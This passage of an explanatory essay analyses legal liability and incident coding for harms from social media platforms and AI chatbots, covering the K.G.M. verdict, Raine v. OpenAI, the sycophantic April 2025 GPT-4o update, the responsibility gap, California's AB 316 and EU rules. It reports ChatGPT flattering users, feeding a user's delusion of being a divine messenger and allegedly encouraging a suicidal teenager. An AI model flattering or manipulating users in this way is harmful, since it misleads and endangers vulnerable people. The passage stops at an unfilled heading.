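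The companies mainly disputed causation. They pointed to difficulties Kaley had faced in childhood before she used either platform, including alleged abuse, and said nobody had diagnosed her with an addiction. According to Product Law Perspective (2026), they also argued that no warning would have changed her behaviour, because she kept using the platforms for their content, not the scrolling mechanism. Google added that YouTube is a streaming platform, not a social media site.

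### What the jury decided

Accounts of the verdict disagree. Chakraborty writes that the jury did not find either company negligent in designing or operating its platform, and held them liable only for failing to warn. Most other reports describe a finding of negligent design as well. The Superior Court of California's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026) and the Superior Court of California's *Verdict Form — YouTube* (2026) settle the matter. Each has the same seven questions, and the jurors answered yes to all of them:

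1. Was the company negligent in the design or operation of its platform?
2. Was that negligence a substantial factor in harming K.G.M.?
3. Did the company know, or should it reasonably have known, that the design or operation was likely to be dangerous for minors?
4. Did it know, or should it have known, that users would not realise this?
5. Did it fail to give an adequate warning?
6. Would a reasonable company have given one?
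7. Was the failure to warn a substantial factor in harming K.G.M.?

The jury therefore found both negligent "design or operation" and a failure to warn, and Chakraborty's account is wrong. But because the first question combines design with operation, the form does not prove that every juror who answered yes found the design negligent.

The third question has also caused confusion. WCCB Charlotte's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* reports that the jury determined that the companies knew of the danger, but jurors could answer yes even if they thought only that the companies should have known. The court's *Verdict Form — Compensatory Damages and Claim of Punitive Conduct* provides better evidence on knowledge. There, the jury found clear and convincing evidence that each company had acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud". The jurors did not have to say which, but each requires awareness,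 so they must have concluded that both companies consciously disregarded or concealed something.

That finding can be true even if neither company wanted to hurt anyone. A coder who reads headlines about "malice" could easily record a purpose to harm, which the jury may never have considered. The verdict would not justify a "yes" under CSET's second taxonomy, which tests whether someone built or deployed a system to do harm. It might justify "Intentional" under the Causal Taxonomy, if a probable outcome counts as an expected one.

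Only nine of the 12 jurors had to agree on each claim. They split 10–2 on negligence and 9–3 on damages and the division of responsibility. They awarded $3 million in compensation and assigned 70 percent of the responsibility to Meta ($2.1 million) and 30 percent to YouTube ($900,000). After a short second phase, they added $3 million in punitive damages, divided the same way.

During that phase Meta's lawyer, Paul Schmidt, argued that the company was not trying to harm users. This might persuade a jury to award less, but it does not rebut a charge of conscious disregard. The jurors also heard that Meta's shareholders' equity was about $217 billion. The $2.1 million award is roughly 0.001 percent of that, too small to deter a company that large unless other plaintiffs win too. A thousand verdicts the size of this one would cost the defendants $6 billion.

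### Appeals and settlements

On 9 June, Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused Meta and Google's request to set the verdict aside or order a new trial, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reported that Meta filed a notice of appeal on 7 July and that Google said YouTube would appeal too. Meta had raised Section 230 again after the verdict, according to the law firm Hollingsworth LLP. An appeal court could overturn the verdict on that ground without disagreeing with the jury about what Meta knew.

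In August, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram to end a trial brought by state attorneys general. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (PBS News, 2026) reports that the deal includes 47 states. *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (Reuters, in Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the August settlements were worth up to $18 billion and included nearly every state and territory.

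The next test cases in Los Angeles produced no verdicts. Two teenagers, whose cases were due for trial after Kaley's, settled or dropped their claims. Jury selection then began on 28 October in a second trial, for two plaintiffs known as S.J. and K.D.B. Both had already settled with TikTok and YouTube, and S.J. had settled with Meta. K.D.B. settled with Meta on 30 October, which left Snap as the only defendant. *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Snap settled with both plaintiffs on 2 November, two days before opening statements were due. Law360's *Snap Inks 11th-Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* confirms that this ended the trial during jury selection.

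These settlements do not establish anything about intent. Suppose a company thinks it has a 75 percent chance of winning, would owe $40 million if it lost, and would spend $5 million on the trial either way. Going to trial would cost it an average of 0.25 × $40 million + $5 million = $15 million, so settling for $12 million would save money even if it believed it had done nothing wrong. A guilty company could make the same calculation. A coder who changed an intent code in either direction because of a settlement would be recording a judgement about the cost of litigation rather than about intent.

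A settlement can also leave coders with less evidence, because the plaintiffs' lawyers no longer present the company's documents in open court. K.G.M. remains the only case in the Los Angeles litigation in which a jury has decided whether the companies acted with malice, oppression or fraud.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 26 August 2025, four months after their son's death. Their original complaint makes seven claims, including strict liability and negligence, each for both defective design and failure to warn. It already alleges that the death was "the predictable result of deliberate design choices", and that executives knew that features fostering emotional attachment would endanger minors without guardrails. But it also describes OpenAI's Model Specifications as "designed to prevent the very harm that killed Adam Raine", which implies that OpenAI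 had written suitable rules and ChatGPT did not follow them.

The family's lawyers then revised their case. Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* drops the description of the rules as protective and treats the rules themselves as part of the problem. Its opening pages now include an account of how OpenAI allegedly weakened its safeguards twice:

| Date | What OpenAI's guidelines told ChatGPT to do, according to the amended complaint |
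|---|---|
| July 2022 | Refuse self-harm content, for instance by replying "I can't answer that" |
| 8 May 2024 | Give users space to feel heard, encourage them to seek support, offer crisis resources, and not "change or quit the conversation" |
| 12 February 2025 | Treat self-harm as a risky situation that needs extra care, no longer as disallowed content, while still not encouraging or enabling it |

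The amended complaint kept the same seven claims, none of which requires an intent to injure, but its factual allegations are very different. If a safeguard fails, the company may only have been careless, but if managers remove one knowing what it was for, a jury may infer that they accepted the danger. The amended complaint alleges that OpenAI made both changes to increase engagement. Its two negligence claims allege oppression and malice under section 3294, on the ground that OpenAI acted in conscious disregard of the safety of minors.

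The guidelines that the complaint quotes do not fully support its reading of them. It alleges that the 2022 rule required ChatGPT to refuse any discussion of suicide, but the quoted text covers only content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm. None of the quoted passages gives engagement as the reason for changing the guidelines. OpenAI might have told ChatGPT to stay in the conversation because a person in crisis could experience a flat refusal as rejection. However, the complaint cites a group of clinicians who recommended in September 2025 that ChatGPT immediately direct users in crisis to human help.

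The complaint is also inconsistent about when the refusal rule disappeared. Most of it gives May 2024, before Adam began using ChatGPT that September, but one paragraph gives February 2025. The later date would fit better with the alleged rise in his use, from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 in April. But his worsening condition could also explain some or all of the increase.

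The evidence about testing bears more directly on knowledge. According to the complaint, GPT-4o scored 100 percent on a test of how it handled requests for self-harm instructions when each test was a single message. When OpenAI later published results for longer conversations, the score was 73.5 percent. On the day the family sued, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions" and that it had "learned over time" about this, but did not say when. The statement would help to prove conscious disregard if senior managers knew of the problem before April 2025, but not if they found out that summer, after Adam had died.

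The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, which could show that the company was able to recognise that a particular user was in danger. For punitive damages, though, the family would need to show that an officer, director or managing agent knew what the software was detecting and chose not to act on it. Suing Altman personally may help, because the complaint alleges that he brought forward GPT-4o's launch to beat Google and overruled staff who wanted more time for safety testing. Even if a jury believed this, it would show that he knew the testing was short, not that he knew the model would encourage a suicidal user.

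OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025. It called the death a tragedy but said a full reading of the chats shows that the death "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about risk factors for self-harm, including recurring suicidal thoughts, that began years before he used it. OpenAI also argued that he had broken terms of use that forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm, as PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* reported. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) said that the original complaint had quoted selectively from the chats, and that the company had given the court the transcripts under seal.

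Most of this concerns causation, not knowledge, but the 100 referrals matter to both. They suggest that the safeguards worked at least some of the time, which makes it harder to call OpenAI's conduct despicable. But they also mean that ChatGPT's responses repeatedly reflected signs of danger, and the jury would want to know why nothing else happened.

The case has been part of the coordinated San Francisco proceedings since February 2026. Nobody has reported a trial date or a ruling on the malice allegation.

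### How the right code depends on the date

A tendency that nobody intended can later become a matter of conscious disregard. A model may start to flatter users because of a training signal that its developers thought harmless. If a senior manager then learns that the flattery is dangerous, and the company could change the model but decides not to, only the later injuries follow from that decision, even though the model's behaviour is the same throughout.

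Suppose a chatbot seriously injures four people a month, starting in January. At the end of June, a study reaches the chief executive and shows what is happening. Engineers have a fix ready by the end of July, but the company waits until the end of October to release it because the fix reduces engagement. The chatbot injures 40 people in total:

- 24 between January and June, when no senior manager knew
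- 4 in July, when the company knew and was working on a fix
- 12 between August and October, when it knew and chose to wait

"Unintentional" is a fair code for the first 24 injuries and probably for the next four. The last 12 involve conscious disregard. A single code for the whole incident would misdescribe many of the injuries.

Knowing about a tendency is different from knowing that it is dangerous. A manager may think flattery is just an annoying habit in the product and learn only later that it can worsen a delusion. Coders should therefore look for when someone senior understood the danger, which may be long after someone first noticed the behaviour. They should also check what the company did next, because section 3294 covers people who deliberately fail to avoid a danger, but not those who sincerely try to avoid it and fail.

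The history of GPT-4o can be divided in this way, using the accounts from OpenAI and The New York Times:

| Period | What OpenAI knew | What it did | Grade that the evidence best supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 24 April 2025 | Some testers had doubts, and some staff reportedly discussed sycophancy | Launched HH | Negligence, or recklessness if a senior manager understood that the flattery was dangerous |
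| 27–29 April 2025 | HH was flattering users at scale | Withdrew it | Negligence at most, since it acted within days |
| After the rollback | Altman had described recent updates, including GG, as too sycophantic | Kept GG | Conscious disregard, but only if senior managers knew of a probable danger |
| From late October 2025 | How many users showed signs of crisis or emotional attachment | Published the estimates and changed how ChatGPT responds | Depends on whether the changes were a serious attempt to deal with the danger |

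The grades could change if lawsuits produce better evidence, particularly for the period after the rollback. The public evidence does not show whether Altman thought GG was likely to hurt anyone.

Conscious disregard depends on what the company knew when it made the decisions that led to the injury, not on what is widely known by the time the coder reads about it. Adam Raine died 13 days before HH came out, so nothing that OpenAI learned from HH can show conscious disregard in his case. His parents have to rely on earlier events, so the dates of the changes to the guidelines matter a lot to them. The K.G.M. verdict gives coders limited help with dates, because Kaley used the platforms for years and the jury did not have to say when either company's conduct became malicious.

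### Does this reward companies for not looking?

The law gives a company's lawyers some reason to advise it not to study its own products, because knowledge can make its legal position worse. Conscious disregard requires awareness of the danger, and a company can approve an employee's misconduct after the fact only if it has actual knowledge of the misconduct and of how outrageous it was.

The size of this incentive depends on the cost of fixing the problem. Suppose a chatbot will do $200 million of harm, but only a quarter of it leads to successful claims, so the company expects to pay $50 million in compensation. A study would cost $1 million and reveal a fix that costs $60 million and prevents 80 percent of the harm. If the company does the study and keeps the design anyway, juries award punitive damages equal to the compensation, as in K.G.M.

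| The company's choice | Compensation | Punitive damages | Study and fix | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never investigate | $50 million | $0 | $0 | $50 million |
| Investigate and keep the design | $50 million | $50 million | $1 million | $101 million |
| Investigate and fix the design | $10 million | $0 | $61 million | $71 million |

The fix would cost $60 million and prevent $160 million of harm, but the company keeps its own costs lowest by never investigating. Without punitive damages, investigating and then doing nothing would cost only $1 million more than staying ignorant. With punitive damages, investigating costs at least $21 million more, whatever the company does afterwards. If the fix cost $20 million instead, investigating and fixing the design would total $31 million and be the cheapest choice. The objection is therefore strongest where a tendency is expensive to remove,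 as one that brings users back every day may well be.

Several things weaken it in practice. Ignorance is no defence to paying compensation if the company should have known of the risk, as the third question on the K.G.M. forms shows. Half of the $6 million award did not require proof that either company actually knew of it. Not looking is even less help against strict liability for a defective design, especially in California, where the company can bear the burden of proof.

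Deliberate ignorance is also hard to maintain. Managers who cancel a study because they fear the result already suspect a danger, and a jury may infer from the cancellation that they knew enough. Companies also receive information without commissioning research. Altman and other OpenAI leaders received strange emails from users in March 2025, and academics publish studies of sycophancy that any developer can read. A complaint from an injured user does not prove that the product caused the injury, but a company that receives many similar complaints and investigates none will find it hard to claim it was unaware.

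Research can also help a company defend itself. Schmidt pointed the K.G.M. jury to Meta's internal efforts to improve safety. The jury still awarded punitive damages, but a company that studied a problem and promptly fixed it would have a much better answer to a charge of conscious disregard. Studying a danger and then ignoring it is most likely to lead to punishment. However, researchers who propose a study cannot be sure that their managers will act on the results, and a cautious lawyer may prefer that nobody writes the results down.

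The rule about senior managers also lets a company do the research and keep the results from anyone whose knowledge would count, a problem these replies do not fully answer. The definition of a managing agent limits this because it depends on authority over policy, not rank. It might include a product head who decides which signals a model's training should reward, but probably not the researcher who found the problem. An executive who told staff not to report such findings would give a jury good evidence of awareness, but a company where findings reach senior managers slowly might escape punitive damages without anyone planning it.

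Incident databases could create the same incentive on a smaller scale. OpenAI's joint study with MIT and its published estimates of users in crisis are among the best evidence of what it knew. A competitor that studied nothing, or published nothing, would leave coders with hardly any evidence of what it knew. If they marked OpenAI's later harms "Intentional" and the competitor's "Unintentional", the competitor would look more innocent, even though its users might be in greater danger. Coders can reduce this bias by treating the absence of an obvious test as evidence about the company's conduct, much as the K.G.M. jurors could hold a company responsible for what it should have known.

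## Harm that nobody foresaw: the responsibility gap and the laws that address it

A company that avoids learning about a danger can still be liable for what it should have known. The case is harder when a company tested its product carefully and could not have found the danger with the knowledge available at the time. Some philosophers think nobody is responsible for such harms, and that learning machines will make them common.

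### Matthias's argument

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the argument its best-known form. He begins with ordinary machines, whose users know from a manual or from everyday life how they behave. Someone who burns down their own house while using a candle properly is responsible, because they knew what candles do and chose to light one. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. In both cases responsibility goes with control, and Matthias thinks that nobody has enough control over a learning machine:

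1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could choose freely between alternatives.
2. A learning machine changes its own rules while it operates, in response to people and surroundings that its makers cannot anticipate. They therefore cannot predict what it will do in a particular situation.
3. They cannot inspect what it has learned either. A neural network holds no list of rules that a programmer could read and correct, so they have to infer its behaviour from tests.
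4. Often nobody can supervise the machine as it runs, because it works too fast or has information that people lack.
5. Nobody therefore has enough control over some of the machine's actions, and holding anyone responsible for them would be unjust.

Matthias adds that society cannot just give up such machines, because simpler ones could not explore planets or control complex traffic. In one of his examples, a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. In another, a robot dog learns to save battery power by galloping and runs into a child. The collision resembles a joint-cause harm, since it resulted from both a decision to let the dog optimise its performance and galloping that nobody had specified.

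He mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, which makes his conclusion broader than his premises support. Under strict liability, a company can owe compensation for a defect that it took every care to avoid, so the absence of blame doesn't settle whether someone should pay.

### How much control OpenAI had

The second premise fits the April 2025 update badly. Matthias's lift keeps learning after the manufacturer has sold it, so nobody can test in advance the version that will strand the executive. HH had finished training before its launch, so OpenAI could test it on the kinds of questions users would ask, and some testers did notice that something was off. OpenAI also withdrew the model within days. A chatbot that remembers its users comes closer to Matthias's description, because each person's history affects the replies in ways no developer can fully test.

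OpenAI could not predict individual replies, but it had some control over how often ChatGPT flattered people. In one of Matthias's own examples, designers had this kind of control over a program that looks for lung cancer cells in tissue samples. They made missed cancers very unlikely and accepted more false alarms in return. They could not predict any particular false alarm, but they decided which kind of mistake the program would make more often. OpenAI made a similar decision when it chose the weights for its reward signals.

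Matthias rejects statistical knowledge as an answer because knowing that 97 percent of lifts work almost perfectly does not guarantee that this one will. There is indeed no guarantee, but responsibility rarely requires one. A driver who habitually runs red lights cannot predict which junction they will crash at, and nobody would excuse them for that reason.

The most common reply to Matthias is that people control the decision to release an unpredictable system, even if they do not control what it does. Someone who lets a tiger loose in a village is responsible if it attacks, even without knowing whom it will bite. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, saying that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without properly advertising their dangers. But he calls this a different point and adds that the manufacturer may have had no safe alternative to sell.

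That answer is somewhat convincing for a diagnostic program in a region with no pathologist, but barely convincing for HH, because the previous version of ChatGPT was already running and OpenAI went back to it.

*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* makes a related argument about American negligence law. Developers may claim that they could not have foreseen a harm because the exact chain of events was new, complex or obscure. The article argues that accepting this claim would misplace responsibility, because a developer would have a stronger defence the less it understood its own system.

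These replies make the gap much smaller but do not close it. Suppose a developer has good reasons to release a system, tests it well and monitors it closely, but the system still injures someone through a tendency that no method known at the time could have predicted. It is then hard to say who deserves blame. HH is not such a case, because researchers had documented sycophancy years earlier.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has the opposite worry. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that when an automated system fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest human, who may have had little control over it. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but here a person absorbs the blame and protects the system and its makers. With a chatbot, that person is usually the user. OpenAI places responsibility on the user when it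 argues that Adam Raine misused ChatGPT, an argument a court may or may not accept.

### Risky agents without intentions

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, point out that many legal rules depend on the intent of the person who caused the harm, and that current AI programs do not have intentions in the way people do. A company might therefore escape liability by replacing an employee with a program. Ayres and Balkin propose treating AI programs as agents that act for people, and holding those people to objective standards, which do not depend on what anyone was thinking.

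They propose two rules. First, courts would presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Second, where the law requires proof that a human defendant acted purposely, knowingly or recklessly, courts would instead ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program acted reasonably. Stricter standards would remain, so a company that used AI to give advice as a trustee would still owe its clients the highest care.

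Ayres and Balkin compare the company to a principal, someone on whose behalf an agent acts. A principal can be liable for what the agent does, for training or supervising it badly, and for hosting a program that creates foreseeable risks for its users. All three fit OpenAI's position in April 2025. ChatGPT was answering on OpenAI's behalf, and OpenAI had trained the model on users' ratings without testing for sycophancy and ran the service.

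Ayres and Balkin apply their proposal to defamation. If someone asks a chatbot to list a person's crimes and it invents some, they think the chatbot should be compared to a badly designed product, not a careless journalist. Different companies may build the underlying model, adapt it and offer it to the public, and each has duties that depend on its role. These duties include choosing training data carefully, testing, filtering, updating the system and warning users. In a case about flattery, a court would likewise examine how OpenAI chose and tested its training signals, without needing to decide whether ChatGPT meant to encourage anyone.

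The proposal has two weaknesses. Ayres and Balkin base their presumption about intent on a comment in an older Restatement, but that comment concerns results that are substantially certain, and a merely foreseeable result is normally a matter for negligence. Their rules also depend heavily on foreseeability, so they usually would not cover a harm that nobody could have foreseen unless strict liability applied. They answer Matthias mainly by arguing that few AI harms are unforeseeable.

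A presumption of intent can help a court decide who pays, but it can be misleading in a database. If a judge presumed that HH intended its users' dependence because the dependence was foreseeable, a coder should not enter "Intentional" on that basis, because the judge would have found out nothing about the model.

Legal scholars have since become more willing to treat an AI system's actions as intentional. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, point to experiments in which autonomous agents kept pursuing a goal and formed strategies that nobody had given them. They propose factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional under a particular legal rule. Like Ayres and Balkin, they see no need to make AI systems legal persons. Legal personhood might allow a company to shift liability onto a program with no assets.

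### California rules out one defence

California has turned part of this reasoning into law. Section 1714.46 of its Civil Code (AB 316), in force since January 2026, applies to defendants who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. They may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no example of a defendant succeeding with this defence, but cited a failed attempt by Air Canada. In 2022, the airline's chatbot wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a discount after flying to his grandmother's funeral. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia disagreed and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt $812.02.

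The technology association TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill. They feared that judges would use it to exclude any evidence about how an AI system behaved, even if it bore on causation or foreseeability. According to the California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), senators amended the bill on 2 September to clarify which defences and evidence remained available. The final text protects evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others, along with any other affirmative defence. The table applies this text to arguments OpenAI could make about HH.

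| Argument | Does section 1714.46 allow it? |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT did this on its own, so OpenAI is not liable | No |
| No reasonable developer could have foreseen that the update would make ChatGPT so sycophantic | Yes, as evidence about foreseeability |
| The user would have come to harm without ChatGPT | Yes, as evidence about causation |
| The user or another company was partly at fault | Yes, as evidence about comparative fault |
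| The sycophancy emerged in training and nobody asked for it | Only in support of a permitted argument, such as the one about foreseeability |

The last row matters most for joint-cause harms. OpenAI could not excuse itself simply because the tendency emerged, but it could present the same facts to a jury as evidence that it had no reason to expect the harm. As before the law changed, the jury would then have to decide whether OpenAI should have expected the harm. A court would also have to decide whether a section that took effect in 2026 applies to injuries from April 2025.

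AB 316 is a modest law. One of its supporters, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, pointed out that it does not make a plaintiff's case easier to prove. Its main benefit is to spare courts an argument that could take years to settle.

Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, said that in several cases "AI has coaxed children into self-harm or even suicide" (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, 2025). She wanted to stop companies from blaming their AI, but a coder who followed her wording would enter "AI" as the responsible entity.

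The section leaves open whether a chatbot is a product, which is still one of the main disputes between OpenAI and plaintiffs. A federal bill, the AI LEAD Act, would settle this by classifying AI systems as products. It would also create a federal product liability claim against their developers. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the bill in September 2025, and the Senate referred it to its Judiciary Committee. If Congress passed it, courts would no longer have to distinguish an app from a service before considering whether an AI system is defective.

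Companies may be more tempted to blame the AI when a goal of keeping users engaged cannot explain its behaviour. In November 2026, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI asked a San Francisco court for an injunction against five AI developers. They alleged that the developers' autonomous agents cause harm that the developers did not intend and cannot reliably prevent.

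### Europe's ban on manipulation

The European Union has gone further by prohibiting some systems whether or not anyone meant them to do harm. Article 5(1)(a) of its AI Act bans certain systems that influence people subliminally or through "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" techniques. It covers both systems that aim to distort people's behaviour in a material way and those that only have that "effect". The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, so it was in force when OpenAI launched HH that April.

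The word "purposefully" seems to require intent, but "effect" seems to make it unnecessary. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published two days after the ban began to apply, resolve the conflict mostly in favour of "effect". Under the guidelines, a technique is purposefully manipulative if someone designed it to influence people in a way that undermines their free choice, or if it "objectively" aims to do so. The company does not have to intend any harm, and the objective can be the AI system's own.

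The guidelines give an example that closely resembles the April update. A system may learn to manipulate people because its training data contain many instances of manipulation, or because manipulation earns a high score in reinforcement learning from human feedback. The ban can apply in either case, regardless of what the company intended. OpenAI launched HH less than three months after the Commission published this warning, so the warning is also evidence that the danger was foreseeable.

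Four conditions must all hold before the ban applies:

| Condition | How it might apply to HH |
|---|---|
| A company put the system on the market or into service, or used it | OpenAI released the model to users |
| The system used a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique | Flattery learned from users' ratings could count as manipulative, and telling a user that he is a divine messenger could count as deceptive |
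| The technique aimed to distort behaviour, or was capable of doing so, by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision | Some users may have made decisions about medication that they would not otherwise have made, but nobody has measured how many |
| The distortion caused significant harm or was reasonably likely to | Stopping medication can be very dangerous, but HH was live for less than a week |

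As an exception to the second condition, a system whose manipulation is "merely incidental" falls outside the ban if the company took appropriate measures against any significant harm that was reasonably likely. Under the guidelines, authorities should also consider whether the company could reasonably have foreseen the harm. These qualifications make the ban much closer to a negligence rule than to the rule about effects it appears to be. A case about HH would probably depend on OpenAI's safeguards and its lack of a deployment test for sycophancy.

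OpenAI could reasonably answer that the guidelines do not bind the courts, which could give "purposefully" its ordinary meaning. The Commission itself wants authorities to read the bans narrowly, because the fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. OpenAI could also argue that a user's distress came from life events it could not have known about, a recognized limit on causation under the guidelines. That argument would be weaker if the transcripts showed ChatGPT encouraging a delusion the user had described to it.

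#### Persuasion or manipulation?

Critics worry that effect-based rules make ordinary persuasion risky. Advertisements, sermons and good teachers change what people do, and some of those people later regret it. The European Commission's main answer is that persuasion is open and leaves people able to judge for themselves, whereas manipulation usually works covertly. Sycophancy fits neither description neatly, because users can see the praise but not that training rewarded the model for giving it.

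A company also cannot always tell from the technique alone whether it is breaking the law. The guidelines allow a therapeutic chatbot to use subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, since these are unlikely to cause significant harm. They also allow a companion chatbot designed to be appealing and humanlike if it is unlikely to cause unhealthy attachment or other serious harm. But a companion that uses emotional cues to make people dependent, with a risk of suicidal behaviour, could fall under the ban. Two apps could start with nearly the same design and only one end up banned, because it attracted more vulnerable users.

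The objection is fair as far as harm is concerned, but it leaves out the ban's other conditions. Suppose a chatbot honestly describes the pleasures and dangers of rock climbing, and a user takes up the sport and breaks a leg. The ban does not apply, because the chatbot did nothing to impair the user's judgement.

For flattery, a developer can test the distinction by giving the model a hundred business plans, half of them good and half hopeless. If the model praises the good plans and criticises the others, its praise gives users useful information. If it calls all of them brilliant, its praise contains no information about the plans and affects users only by pleasing them. The test would not settle every legal case, but it would give a developer good evidence of which kind of praise its model produces.

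### Europe's new product liability rules

The AI Act provides for fines but not compensation. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces product liability rules from 1985, lets people claim compensation without proving intent or carelessness. It covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, because the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed "after 9 December" in the original text to "after 8 December". The new rules cannot apply to HH, so the analysis below imagines that OpenAI launched the same update in Europe a few days after they took effect.

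**Product.** The directive expressly covers software, including software used over the internet without installation. This avoids much of the American dispute over whether software is a product or a service. A substantial update can count as a new product, so the rules could apply to ChatGPT even though it is older than they are. However, information is not a product, and OpenAI might argue that an injured user is complaining about information in ChatGPT's replies. A claimant would therefore do better to argue that the trained model was defective than to challenge any single sentence it produced.

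Damage includes medically recognised harm to a person's psychological health. This would cover a psychotic episode, but not embarrassment about having believed a chatbot's praise. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that the rules cover injuries to people and not lost money, so someone who left a job because ChatGPT praised a bad business plan could not recover the lost wages under them. A company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable even without fault, which would matter for a companion app that runs on another developer's model.

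**Defect.** A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts must consider its foreseeable uses and the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. The directive's preamble addresses Matthias's problem almost directly. It states that a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Matthias's robot dog would be an easy case under this principle, because the manufacturer chose to let it experiment with its own movements.

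**Proof.** Claimants must prove the defect, the damage and the connection between them, but the directive makes this easier. According to the European Parliament's summary, they can ask a court for access to relevant evidence that the manufacturer holds. Courts must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose what the court has ordered, or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. They must also presume a defect, its causal role or both if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the claim is likely to be right. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

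A claimant could use the directive's presumption about safety rules to argue that a breach of the AI Act's ban on manipulation, Article 5(1)(a), is evidence of a defect. The Commission describes the Act's logic as one of product safety, which would support this argument. If courts accept the argument, a regulator's finding against a company would help its injured users win compensation.

The **development risk** defence matters most for emergent tendencies. As *EU Product Liability Directive 101* explains, a manufacturer can escape liability if the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This test is objective, so the defence does not cover tendencies that the developer merely failed to predict. It would not help OpenAI to show that its own staff had failed to notice the sycophancy, because other researchers had published ways to measure it.

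Knowledge gained after a product's launch also counts while the manufacturer still controls the product, and the manufacturer cannot avoid liability by saying that its own update introduced the defect later. OpenAI has this control over ChatGPT because it runs it on its own servers and can change it at any time. If a tendency was undiscoverable when a model came out, that would stop being a good defence once researchers had found a way to detect it, even if the model had not changed.

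The defence leaves a small part of Matthias's gap open, because an injured person must bear the cost of a defect that was undiscoverable. Member states can close that part too by removing the defence, but they must notify the Commission, and any new exception must be specific, justified and proportionate.

#### What depends on each country

A European directive sets out what member states' laws must achieve, and each state must then write it into national law. The deadline is 9 December 2026. In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person generally cannot rely on the directive alone to sue a private company, although judges must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can. A user in one country could therefore have a stronger claim than a user in another who received the same reply from the same model.

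The Commission also proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger and wanted liability to also cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules.

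Kokalari's answer is weak on compensation, because the AI Act provides none. The new product liability rules are a better answer, but they too leave out lost money and harm from systems not yet on the market. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, interviewed the Italian Socialist Brando Benifei about the further difficulty of assigning responsibility along the chain of companies behind an AI system.

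### Does liability without foresight deter useful products?

The usual argument against making companies pay for harm they could not foresee is that they will release fewer good products. Suppose a new chatbot is worth $100 million, of which the company keeps $20 million as profit and users get the rest, but it unexpectedly causes $30 million of harm. Society is still $70 million better off, but a company that had to pay for all the harm would lose $10 million. Users would still want the product if the company raised its prices enough to cover the loss, but that is harder to do when the chatbot is free.

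Ayres and Balkin offer a partial reply, which is that American law often requires proof of a person's state of mind so that people will not be afraid to speak, and an AI program has no such freedom to protect and cannot be frightened into silence. In Counterman v. Colorado, for example, the Supreme Court required prosecutors in an online threats case to show that the defendant understood the effect of his words. But the company behind an AI program can be frightened into silence, and its users may then lose something valuable. Ayres and Balkin seem to accept this when they discuss defamation, where they prefer negligence partly because it can adapt without discouraging useful innovation.

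The objection is also less straightforward than the example suggests, because a company cannot plan for a particular $30 million harm that it does not foresee. It knows only that new products sometimes go wrong in ways that no test reveals, which gives it a reason to buy insurance, keep looking for problems after launch, and release changes gradually. If OpenAI had given HH to 1 percent of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users for the first week, 5 million people would have used it, and complaints about its flattery would probably still have arrived within days.

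## Recording joint causes in an incident database

A judge deciding whether OpenAI is liable for HH would want to know what the company chose and why, and what it knew and when. A database entry coded "AI" and "Unintentional" includes none of this. Editors could record more of it by changing the form that coders fill in.

### Four possible changes

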